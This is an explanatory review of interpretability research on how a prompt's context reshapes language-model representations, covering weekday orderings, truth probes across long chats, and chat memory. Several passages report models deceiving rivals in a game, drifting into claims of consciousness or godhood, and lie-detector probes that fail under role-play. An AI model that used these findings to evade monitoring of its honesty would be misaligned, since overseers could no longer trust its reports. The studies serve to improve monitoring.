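ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* suggests that the grid could also be a side effect of simpler processes. Induction heads can solve the task without any map, because if "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, it is a valid step after "apple" now. These heads depend on previous-token heads, which add information about the previous word to the current word's vector. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so the average vector for "apple" contains some information about each of its neighbours, which brings the vectors of neighbouring words closer together.

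A simulation confirmed that this is enough to produce a grid. It started with 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and a clear grid appeared in the plot after one round. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 90 to about 40 percent but left the grid in place. Disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 30 percent and broke up the grid.

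So the model can have the grid and still predict badly, which means the grid alone probably doesn't produce the predictions. One weakness of the explanation based on previous-token heads is that these heads work from the start of the prompt, while the grid becomes clear only after many words.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model both copies and infers the structure. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both layouts in the activations, in separate sets of directions. They also inserted the final activation from a prompt about one graph into a prompt about the other. The predictions switched to the first graph, even for links that had never occurred in the receiving prompt. This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because the prompt that supplied the activation was a 1,400-token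 walk that almost certainly contained those links, so the activation may have carried over a copied prediction.

Even if a model forms a map, it may be unable to use it for other tasks. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models. They reliably continued a random walk but did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and the next word had to come in the reply, even though the layout in the activations was about equally clear in both cases. The models also had trouble with a new task on the same grid, such as naming the word two steps below a given one. On the small grid they were right about 40 percent of the time, and when the words reappeared in the examples for this task, the words' vectors reflected the grid less well than they had during the walk.

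Accuracy rose considerably when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, to more than 75 percent for some models. Models seem to do better when they are told the relations than when they must infer them from a long walk.

### Changing the order of the week

In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) stated the new relations as a rule. Their prompt described a redefined calendar, listed the seven days in a scrambled order that looped back to the start, and said the normal order did not apply. It then asked a question such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?" They took the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the layers. For each day, they averaged these activations over 36 questions that varied in wording and number of steps.

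They used RSA to compare the days with an ideal ring, in which the distance between two days is the number of steps between them by the shorter route:

distance between positions i and j = the smaller of |i − j| and 7 − |i − j|

In Gemma 4 31B, the score was 0.87 for the imposed order and −0.03 for the usual one, averaged over ten scrambled orders. In Qwen 3.5 27B, the scores were 0.67 and −0.01. When the prompt gave Gemma the usual order instead, the result reversed, so the method does not find whichever order the researchers look for. Before measuring, David and Fomin subtracted the average of the seven vectors to remove their common part.

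David and Fomin tested whether a context produces this result only by moving Monday and the other days to new places on a ring that the model already has. They told the model that the days formed a hierarchy, in which some days were the parents of others. The ring disappeared, and days on the same level moved closer together, with an RSA score for levels of 0.67 in Gemma and 0.68 in Qwen. Moving days around an existing ring therefore cannot be the general explanation. They call the new shape a tree, but the evidence is mainly for its levels, and they do not claim that the distances reproduce its branches. Rings and levels also formed among unrelated nouns such as "river" and "chair", for which the model could not already have stored such a structure.

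In the last experiment, the researchers used activation patching to replace the activation at the day named in the question with the activation for another day from the same context. If the question named Monday and the new activation came from Friday, the model should give the day after Friday. When the prompt used the scrambled order, both large models always gave the day after Friday in that order. When it used the usual order, they said Saturday.

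This result most directly shows that the model takes the day's identity from that position and combines it with whatever order the context gives. David and Fomin describe it as evidence that the model uses the new map. But replacing Monday's activation with Friday's has the same effect as asking about Friday, so any procedure that answers such questions correctly would pass this test. The researchers accept that the experiment does not identify the direction that carries the order.

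The models also used the new order less accurately than they would if they had a complete map of it. They always got the next day right, but when they had to answer immediately, overall accuracy on questions that asked for one to six steps was only 57 percent for Gemma and 44 percent for Qwen. When the prompt made them work through the steps one at a time, accuracy rose to 100 percent for Gemma and 99 percent for Qwen.

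### What happened in smaller models

The table shows the RSA scores for weekdays and the success rates for patching. Patching succeeded if the model answered with the day after the substituted one in the prompt's order. Each success rate is from the layer where that model did best, and guessing would succeed 14 percent of the time.

| Model | RSA, imposed order | RSA, usual order | Patching, imposed order | Patching, usual order |
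|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 73% | 100% |

Size matters, but the models fail in different ways. The two smallest Gemma models formed a rough version of the imposed ring, yet patching with the usual order worked poorly or not at all. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the usual ring for weekdays, but for months it favoured the imposed order by 0.60 to 0.19. In the smaller models, patching also worked only in early layers, where substituting an activation is almost the same as changing the word. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.08 for the imposed order and, according to David and Fomin, did not build the map.

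### The day's own vector keeps the usual order

All the scores for the imposed order come from activations at the end of the question. At the day's name, David and Fomin found the usual week in Gemma 4 31B's activations, with Monday next to Tuesday. The imposed order became dominant between the day's name and the end of the question.

The causal mask cannot explain why the usual order remained stronger in the vector at "Monday", because the rule came before the question and attention could have brought the new order there. The vector seems to represent the day in the question much as it would in any other prompt, and the model seems to apply the rule afterwards. The patching result fits this account, since the same substitution led to different answers under different rules.

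The context, then, may not have changed the concept of Monday at all. The vector at the end of a question has to hold more than the day. In Zhou's experiments on lists of facts, a fact's place in the list explained between 29 and 66 percent of the differences between questions in this final vector, while the person named in the question explained none. The weekday prompts also contained a numbered list, so the final vector might have reflected Monday's place in that list even if the model's concept of Monday stayed the same.

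In Gemma, the distance between the representations of two days depended on the relation stated in the prompt as well as on their positions in the list. The first and last days were far apart in the list, but their representations were about as close as those of neighbouring days when the prompt said that the last day led back to the first. Without that statement, they were about twice as far apart.

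The likely answers may also have contributed. If the model is unsure how to count the steps, questions about two days that are neighbours in the imposed order will have similar likely answers, which could make their final vectors similar. David and Fomin partly controlled for this with prompts that only mentioned a day or told a short story about it. In Gemma, the imposed order still scored higher than the usual one, but by 0.52 and 0.46 instead of 0.90. The questions therefore probably account for some of the effect, but not all.

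We would therefore expect the vector at "python" in the card game question "What does a python beat?" to stay close to the vector for "boa", and the vector at the question mark to reflect the game's rules. The vector at "python" could match the one in a prompt about a zoo, even though the two prompts lead to different answers about pythons. Nobody has run this test, and weekdays may be a special case because their usual order is so well established.

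### Why the studies disagree less than they seem to

Park and colleagues looked at the weekdays' own tokens and found that the usual order of the week stayed dominant. David and Fomin found the same at those tokens, but they looked mainly at the end of a question, where the usual order was no longer dominant. In both studies, the answers of capable models followed the context.

The studies also differ in how the context conveyed the new order. A random walk only shows which words follow each other, while a rule states the new order and cancels the old one. Lepori and colleagues found that the same open models did much better with stated coordinates, which suggests that this difference matters. Model size could matter as well. The weekday result of Park and colleagues comes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a model of that size and family failed under the stated rule too. Giving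 one model both kinds of prompt and examining both positions would separate these explanations, but no one has done this yet.

The studies that found stable relations used contexts that did not contradict what the model had learned, which makes them easier to reconcile with the others. The effect of context may also depend on the task. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that the path of activations in Gemma 2 models became straighter through natural text and grid walks, but that this pattern broke down in question answering and in tasks taught through a few examples. It concludes that models do not use a single mechanism for all kinds of context.

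### Is the old structure rearranged or a new one built?

David and Fomin leave this open. For unrelated nouns, the model has no existing ring to rearrange, so it must build one from the prompt. For weekdays, it could either build a new ring or rearrange the one it has, and the measurements at the end of the question would look the same in either case.

In their own result for the day's name, the usual order is still there after the model has processed the rule, so their claim elsewhere in the paper that the context overwrites the stored structure is unlikely to hold in general. The weekday plots by Park and colleagues also suggest that the context adds a new structure to the stored one. The usual ring was intact in the first two components, where it should have disappeared if the model had rearranged it, and the new ring lay in other directions. These plots come from a smaller model and from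 prompts without a stated rule, so they may not apply to the end of a question in a large model.

A direct test would remove the directions that encode the usual circular order of the week from the activations at the day's name, then check whether the imposed order still forms. The model must still be able to tell the days apart after the removal. If it can, and the imposed order still forms, that order does not depend on the usual one, but if the imposed order disappears, the model was probably building it from the usual one.

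## What does a long conversation do to the concepts in it?

The calendar rule in David and Fomin's prompts took effect at once, but a chat usually changes the context gradually, because each message is added to the same text. By the twentieth turn, the model processes the word "python" after everything either side has said about pythons. A direction that tracked some property at the start may no longer track it by then.

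In a chat model, the vectors at earlier mentions of a word stay the same as the conversation grows, because the causal mask prevents later text from affecting them. In BERT-style models, later words can change the vectors of earlier ones. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, added words to a sentence one at a time, reran the BERT-style model RoBERTa after each addition, and measured how far the vectors of earlier words moved. The paths of these vectors almost perfectly distinguished garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation, from clearer versions. To measure the effect of a conversation on a chat model, researchers have to add the same test text at different points and compare the new activations.

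### The same questions at every turn

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to study factuality, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They balanced their yes/no questions so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the word "yes". Some questions were generic, covering basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity. Others concerned the topic of one conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

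At each point in a conversation, they added a question with the answer "Yes", then the same question with the answer "No", and saved the activation at the answer both times. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. They trained a probe on 90 percent of the generic questions to tell factual answers from false ones. The probe gives each answer a score, w · h + b, and the margin measures how far the factual answers are ahead:

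margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer)

The constant b cancels, as does any shift that affects both answers equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about qualia, where the researchers count "No" as factual. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If "No" scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2 after ten turns, the question adds −3, and the probe wrongly ranks "Yes" above "No".

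### Opposite day

A short experiment shows how such a probe can mislead. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted model plays along and gives two wrong answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the sun. After these three turns, the probe's margin was negative on science questions it had not seen in training. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

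Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the situation calls for. In ordinary chats this is also the factual answer, so the training data could not separate the two. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labelled by the real facts. A direction that tracks only the expected answer would fail on these examples, so the new direction had to work both with and without the opposite-day instruction. They used this corrected direction in the experiments that follow, except the steering test.

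### Consciousness and chakras

One test conversation was part of a published exchange about whether a chatbot is conscious. In another, a user and a model discuss the spiritual power of chakras, the body's energy centres in some Indian traditions, until the model describes itself as a god. The researchers replayed both scripts as if Gemma had written them, with its name in the text, although it had written neither.

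In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the topic became negative. The direction now ranked the claim that the model has qualia above the denial. (Whether a model could have qualia is disputed, but the reversal doesn't depend on who is right, since it concerns a change between the start of the conversation and the end. The chakra questions have less ambiguous answers.)

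The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness, so it does not matter much who wrote the model's side. In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The representations of the answers swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

Fiction changed the margin much less than the conversations did. The margin hardly changed when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's reply described a civilization inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious.

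The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user asks the model to review its answers and the model criticizes them. The margin for chakra questions moved a good part of the way back but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, even though Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly.

The reversals appeared in most layers where the probe worked, from about layer 24 onwards. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. In Qwen3 14B, Lampinen and colleagues could repeat only the opposite-day test, because the model got 52 percent of the consciousness questions right without any conversation, too close to chance for a reversal to be meaningful.

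If a direction's relation to the answers changes, steering with it may also have a different effect. Testing this required a direction from the token before the answer, so the researchers chose the one there that best predicted a "yes". Without a conversation, adding this direction made Gemma say yes more often. After the chakra conversation, adding it made Gemma say yes to the chakra questions less often. Its effect on the consciousness questions was about the same before and after the conversation. A developer who has checked a steering vector in one long conversation could therefore get the opposite of the intended effect in another. The experiment does not show that the original factuality direction influences answers, because that direction came from a different token position.

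### Why did the generic questions stay the same?

The most likely reason is that nothing in the conversations called for different answers to them. The table shows how often Gemma gave the factual answer.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
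| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The opposite-day conversation changed the answers to all questions, and the uncorrected probe reversed on general science. After the chakra conversation, Gemma gave no factual answers about chakras, but its accuracy on general facts hardly changed. The effect on questions about the model's identity was in between, which makes sense because "Are you a large language model?" is related to the topic once the model has called itself a god.

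If length alone had degraded the activations, or if the whole space had rotated, the probe should also have failed on generic questions such as the one about sound in a vacuum, but its results on those stayed stable. The direction was therefore global in one respect, because it was learned from short prompts and still sorted general facts after a long conversation. But where it placed a particular claim depended on the context.

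Those two findings are compatible. The word "here" always refers to the speaker's location, which differs between conversations. A direction could likewise represent "what the current speaker would assert" in every context, while the assertions on one side of it change with the speaker. Alternatively, the direction may represent truth on most topics but stop doing so on the topic of the conversation, which would make it more like the concepts that Bolukbasi and colleagues found to hold only within one collection of texts.

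### Did the model's representation of truth change?

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the representations follow the role the model is playing, rather than reflecting a deeper change in what it knows. The two-sided argument is their best evidence, since a lasting change should not reverse with every message. The fiction result also fits, because a model telling a story about a civilization inside the sun is not speaking as someone who lives there.

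Other work shows that roles do shift during chats. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the average activation of models playing various characters from their average activation as a normal assistant, and tracked three models along the resulting direction in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end in chats about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like chats and in philosophical chats about AI similar to the consciousness conversation. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. This dependence on the latest message could explain the quick swings in the argument, although nobody has measured both directions in the same conversation.

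*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B while it played 15 historical characters, including Darwin. The probes scored claims that the character would have accepted but that are false today, such as the claim that an invisible aether transmits light. With a prompt, or with up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, these claims scored slightly higher than falsehoods the character would have rejected, but stayed among the false ones. Some kinds of further training, which change the weights, caused larger shifts. The prompting results are evidence that playing a role does not deeply change how the model represents truth, but a character description differs from a conversation in which the model has already argued for the claims.

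The remaining possibility is that the probe never measured truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how this can happen with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In chats with allies, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained there could be tracking either. In chats with rivals they are always opposite, which means that

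score as a truth probe = 1 − score as a probe for the required answer

The true number could still be read from the activations of a Gemma 2 model that had learned to deceive every rival, though it may have been only a copy of the prompt. A probe trained on both kinds of chat scored 1.000 on these activations, where the score is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. A different probe scored 0.006 on the same activations, which taken alone could suggest that the model had lost or hidden the truth.

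This explains the first opposite-day result well, but it explains the later reversals less well, because the corrected training data include cases where the true answer and the expected answer differ. In those cases, however, the answers differ only because an explicit instruction says to invert everything. The chakra conversation contains no such instruction, and a probe that can handle an explicit rule may still track the expected answer rather than the true one when a role determines what is expected.

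*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful comparison, because one of its three models was also Gemma 3 27B. The models played 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed a truthful reply and a false one after the same character prompt, much as Lampinen and colleagues placed "Yes" and "No" after the same conversation. Several published probes did badly. One that works by asking the model whether it has just lied scored 0.90 in Llama 3.3 70B when each reply followed its own prompt, and 0.33 when both followed the character prompt. In further tests, most of the probes gave higher scores to answers that obeyed an instruction than to true answers.

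Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, negated facts and questions with instructions to answer wrongly. This training is close to the opposite-day correction, but the new probe did not reverse. It scored 0.976 in Llama and at least 0.900 in all three models. Gemma 3 27B therefore has a direction that separates fact from falsehood while it plays a character who denies the facts.

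Any of three differences could explain why one corrected probe reversed and the other held up. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, read the activation at the end of a full-sentence reply instead of at "Yes" or "No", and asked about the Moon landing and the shape of the Earth rather than the model's own mind. A correction can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe about lying passed all three tests for misleading cues almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

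Both explanations may be partly right. The direction in the chakra conversation may have tracked what the model would assert in its current role, while information about the ordinary facts survived elsewhere in the activations. Applying the newer probe to that conversation would test this. No one seems to have done it, though the probe and the conversation use the same model.

### Does the direction itself turn?

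Lampinen and colleagues kept the direction fixed and watched the answers move along it. One can also find a new direction in each context and measure the angle between them. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, did this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they instructed the model to support it in one prompt and to refute it in another, and calculated

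truth vector = activation for the true answer − activation for the false answer

once with a background passage and once without. The two vectors were almost at right angles in early layers and became more alike in the middle layers, but they never matched completely. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than random or unrelated text did.

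The angle measures how a passage changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it. It is less informative about truth than its name suggests, because changing a statement's label from true to false would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them the same.

Another risk of fitting a new probe for each context is that an apparent change in the representation may come from the fitting. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of a prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. With a new probe for each version, scores on rival chats ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made it look as if some prompts had inverted the representation of truth. With one fixed probe, they ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000.

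*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that context that should have no bearing on whether a statement is true can still move the statement a sizeable distance along a fixed direction. A monitor with a fixed threshold could therefore make mistakes long before any margin becomes negative.

### Beliefs formed from a prompt

There is no agreed scale for measuring a change in questions about consciousness. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Shape of Beliefs* by giving Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one came close to the actual curve. The researchers call this inferred distribution a belief, and they knew what it should be because they had chosen the curve.

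In one list, the average jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The average of the model's predictions followed quickly. The spread of the predictions widened at first, as it would if the model gave some probability to both curves, and took about 300 tokens to return to the right value. The activations moved from one region to another over the same stretch of text.

Activations for averages between 300 and 700 lay along a curve, so a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along. In an extreme case, the probe could get the order backwards. Suppose that three increasing averages have the activations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The second entry rises between the first two averages and falls between the last two. A probe that learned from the first pair that a higher second entry means a higher average would get the later pair backwards, although the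 model had used one consistent curve throughout. Sarfati and colleagues studied only numbers, so it is unknown whether anything like this happened in the chakra conversation.

A score can change without the direction changing its meaning. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting a story was after each sentence. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Meandering on Manifolds*, an account of the work by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it. They also trained linear probes to predict those ratings from the activation at the end of the sentence, without asking the model anything. The probes worked well on new stories. In one of these, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there.

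Here the same probe remained useful throughout the story, and its score changed because the story changed. This may be partly because its training examples came from every stage of many stories, whereas the factuality probe was trained only on empty prompts and opposite day. Lubana and colleagues' point about sparse autoencoders, that context builds up over a text, also applies to probes.

### Does this apply to "python"?

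All of these studies follow properties of a statement, a speaker or a whole text, so applying their results to a noun such as "python" is an inference that needs care. Someone who comes to believe that pythons are venomous usually still has the same concept of a python. Likewise, the chakra questions could reverse while the model represented chakras exactly as before. Lampinen and colleagues did not measure the activations at the word "chakra", so their results cannot show whether this happened.

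The closest test with nouns measured only the model's output. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) told a model that one word now meant another, for example that "letter" means "mouse", and had it complete sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 pairs of words, the probability of the redefined word rose from 0 to 59 percent on average, and that of the usual word fell from 18 to 2 percent. The model clearly used the new definition, but it could have swapped one word for the other at the end without changing its representation of mice.

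When a user and an assistant took turns describing characters, Bogdan and Lindsey found that the user's characters persisted slightly more strongly in the model's later activations than the assistant's did. One slot seemed to hold characters that the current speaker had described earlier. The activations for a later "python" might therefore differ depending on whether the user or the assistant had mentioned the snake, even if the word's sense was the same.

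None of these studies tracks a noun's activations through a chat with a decoder-only model. Researchers could do this by finding a snake direction in separate short prompts, then adding two test sentences after every turn of a conversation, "The zoo's python ate a rat" and "The script I wrote in python crashed". They would score "python" along the snake direction in each sentence and subtract the second score from the first. They could repeat this in three equally long conversations, one about pet snakes, one in which the user and model agree to use "python" for something else, and one about cooking. If the difference between the scores shrank equally in all three, length would be the likely cause. If it shrank only after the agreement, the conversation would have changed how the model represents the word, but the researchers would still need to check whether the snake had kept its own direction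 under another name, such as "boa".

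## Does saved chat history link separate conversations?

A chat application can save last week's conversation about a pet python alongside today's conversation about a Python script, but the model itself stores neither. It can use information from an earlier conversation only if the new context includes that information, usually as text, or if someone has retrained the weights in between.

### How a chat continues

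Even within one conversation, the model starts from the beginning with every message. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", so a program continuing a chat has to send the earlier messages along with the new one. OpenAI can also store those messages on its servers, so that the program only sends a reference to them. But the model still has to process them, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

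This adds up quickly. If each turn adds 200 tokens, the twentieth request contains 4,000 tokens, and the twenty requests together contain

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42,000 tokens

The re-sent text may also differ from what the model processed the first time. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and in OpenAI's system, whether that reasoning returns to the context in later turns depends on the model and settings. When a chat gets too long for the context window, Anthropic's application has Claude summarize it and replaces the history with the summary. The model then continues the same chat from a summary of what the user said about the snake.

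### What memory features add

Memory features extend this to new conversations. In Anthropic's example, Claude writes down a preference on Tuesday, and the application inserts the note before the user's first message on Thursday. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves such notes by topic during the chat. A few organizations still have an older version that summarizes their chats every 24 hours. Claude can also search old chats and bring relevant information into the current one.

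ChatGPT's memory started with individual notes and has moved towards summaries. The first version, from April 2024, mostly saved things when the user clearly asked it to. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, describes a background process that combines information from many chats and revises it over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. The process drops some information. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory does not keep every detail and that ChatGPT does not search the chat history for every response.

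Google's Gemini similarly uses both saved facts and past chats. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users can save facts about themselves, such as that they don't own a car. Citron (2025) announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* that Gemini could also use relevant past chats. Google's *Personal Intelligence* adds that Gemini determines whether past chats, the user's instructions or connected apps such as Gmail could help with a prompt. *Personal Intelligence* doesn't specify whether the model then receives whole passages or summaries.

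In both Claude and ChatGPT, a saved note can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. The note is a separate piece of text, and a new conversation can use it without access to the old one.

### Four ways to start the next conversation

Suppose a user had a long chat about a pet python last week and now writes "My python is slow today". The application could send the model this message alone, or add the full old chat, a summary of it, or one retrieved note.

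Because of the causal mask, the new run reproduces the old activations only up to the first token where the two texts differ. In the table, the application starts every conversation with the same 1,000 tokens of instructions, and the old chat was 4,000 tokens long.

| What comes between the instructions and the new message | Positions with the same activations as last week | What the new "python" can draw on, besides the instructions and "My" |
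|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | Nothing |
| The full old chat | 5,000 | Everything in the old chat |
| A summary | About 1,000 | The summary |
| One retrieved note | About 1,000 | The note |

With no history, the model may well give advice about slow code. The other three contexts can all make it clear that the user means the snake, but only the full history reproduces the activations from last week's chat, apart from small rounding differences.

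Saved chat history links separate conversations only if the same text comes before the old chat in both. If the user pastes the chat into a new conversation below the words "Here is what we discussed", all its tokens follow different text, and the model computes new activations for them. A changed date or a new memory note in the instructions has the same effect on everything after it.

When the model reads a summary such as "The user keeps a pet python", it computes new activations from scratch. The vector at "python" may resemble the vectors from last week's chat, because the same weights produced both, but it would also resemble those from a stranger's chat about a snake. The summary preserves only the information from that chat that its words contain, so if it leaves out that the user's snake stopped eating on Monday, the model cannot use that fact.

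A retrieved note may repeat the user's exact words, but the model computes new activations for them if the text before them has changed. If the search returns "It sheds about once a month" without the sentence that introduced the snake, the model also has to infer what "it" refers to. The search may even return a note about the wrong python. An earlier use of "post" made ChatGPT more likely to give "post" the same sense later, so a note about a pet python could plausibly make a model more likely to interpret "python" as the snake in a question about a slow script.

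### Why a cache is not a memory

If the software reuses the stored keys and values for the shared opening, the model processes each token in the twenty-turn chat only once, for a total of 4,000 tokens instead of 42,000.

Caching saves a lot of computation, but it gives the model no extra information, since the model could recompute the whole cache from the text. The software also can't reuse a cached "python" in a prompt with a different beginning. "My pet python sheds its skin" and "My python script crashed" are the same only up to the first token, so the software could reuse at most the computation for "My".

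Retraining is different because it changes the weights, which every conversation uses. It can change how the model processes "python" even in a new chat that contains no notes. The "glam" training in *Perturbation*, for example, carried over from one sentence to others. If an application resends an old chat after retraining, the same text produces different activations.

Companies can retrain models on users' chats, but this is separate from memory. OpenAI may use chats from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless the user turns off a setting, and by default it does not train on content from business accounts. Training on a chat makes small changes to numbers the model uses in every conversation, rather than storing the chat for later retrieval. One user's mention of a pet python would probably have no noticeable effect.

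### Do separate conversations agree about a concept?

If neither conversation has saved history, the main thing they share is the model's weights. Researchers can therefore ask about a concept in separate prompts and see how far the weights alone make the answers agree.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. But models that had defined a concept correctly failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain constraints, and 40 percent of the time when asked to edit one. They also misjudged whether something was an example a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. GPT-4o, for instance,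 correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that did not follow it.

The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages. It argues that a person who can define a haiku almost certainly understands what a haiku is, but that we can't infer the same of a language model. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that this is wrong about people, since students often memorize definitions without understanding them. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by also requiring several correct classifications before they credited a model with understanding. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on later tasks. But this doesn't show that people would have done better, because the researchers didn't give people the same tests.

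Failure on one task also doesn't show that a model lacks the concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion, which can depend on factors such as the prompt's format or the tokenizer. For example, a model may fail at rhymes or haiku because tokens don't directly show how a word sounds or how many syllables it has.

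Another test in the 2025 paper is closer to the question of separate conversations. Mancoridis and colleagues asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed it its own output in a separate query and asked whether it was an example. The two answers conflicted about 11 percent of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 1.5 percent for o3-mini to 32 percent for GPT-4o. (The paper doubles these figures, so that 1 means no better than guessing.)

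They conclude that "models contain conflicting representations of the same idea", but this goes beyond the evidence because they measured only answers. A model could use the same representation to write a slant rhyme and to recognize one, and still make a mistake in one of those tasks.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, repeated this kind of test with newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 491 concepts and 12 tests, in which a model produced something and then judged it in a separate call. They corrected the scores for guessing:

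score = (agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes/no test, 80 percent agreement gives (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6.

| What the model produced and then judged | Average score, ten models |
|---|---|
| A valid example of the concept | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | 0.67 |
| A list of valid examples | 0.60 |
| A correct answer with a correct explanation | 0.66 |
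| A correct answer with an incomplete explanation | −0.08 |

The 2025 result is equivalent to 0.78 on this scale, the same as the average of the first two rows, which are the most similar tests. The concepts and the mix of models were different, so the equal scores don't show whether models improved over the year. GPT-4o, the least consistent model in 2025, came close to perfect agreement on several of the 2026 tests about examples and properties. The scores evidently depend heavily on the concepts and the wording of the test.

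Part of the disagreement was also chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the tests five times each with identical prompts and settings, and on average 92.3 percent of a test's runs gave its most common result. However, a tendency to say yes can make a model look more consistent than it is, because a model that answers yes to everything will always accept its own valid examples. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

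### Consistent wording, consistent answers

A model can give conflicting answers even when the prompt is identical. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) gave models 270 questions about computer security and privacy, ten times each. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0 percent of them consistently, Gemini 3.1 94.4 percent, and Claude 4.7 92.2 percent. The standard was fairly lenient, since the ten answers only had to support each other more than they conflicted.

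If the application sends exactly the same text each time, the model computes the same activations for the question, apart from rounding. Some of the answers still conflicted. The software usually picks each token with some randomness, and one different token near the start can lead to contradictory advice, even when the model represents the question the same way.

Separate conversations can also produce different answers because the question is worded differently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions, and the answers often changed with the wording even with random token selection turned off. In many cases a model got at least one version right and another wrong, which suggests that its weights contained what it needed but that not every phrasing led the model to use it. A model might know that pythons are not venomous,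 for example, and still answer incorrectly when a user phrases the question unusually.

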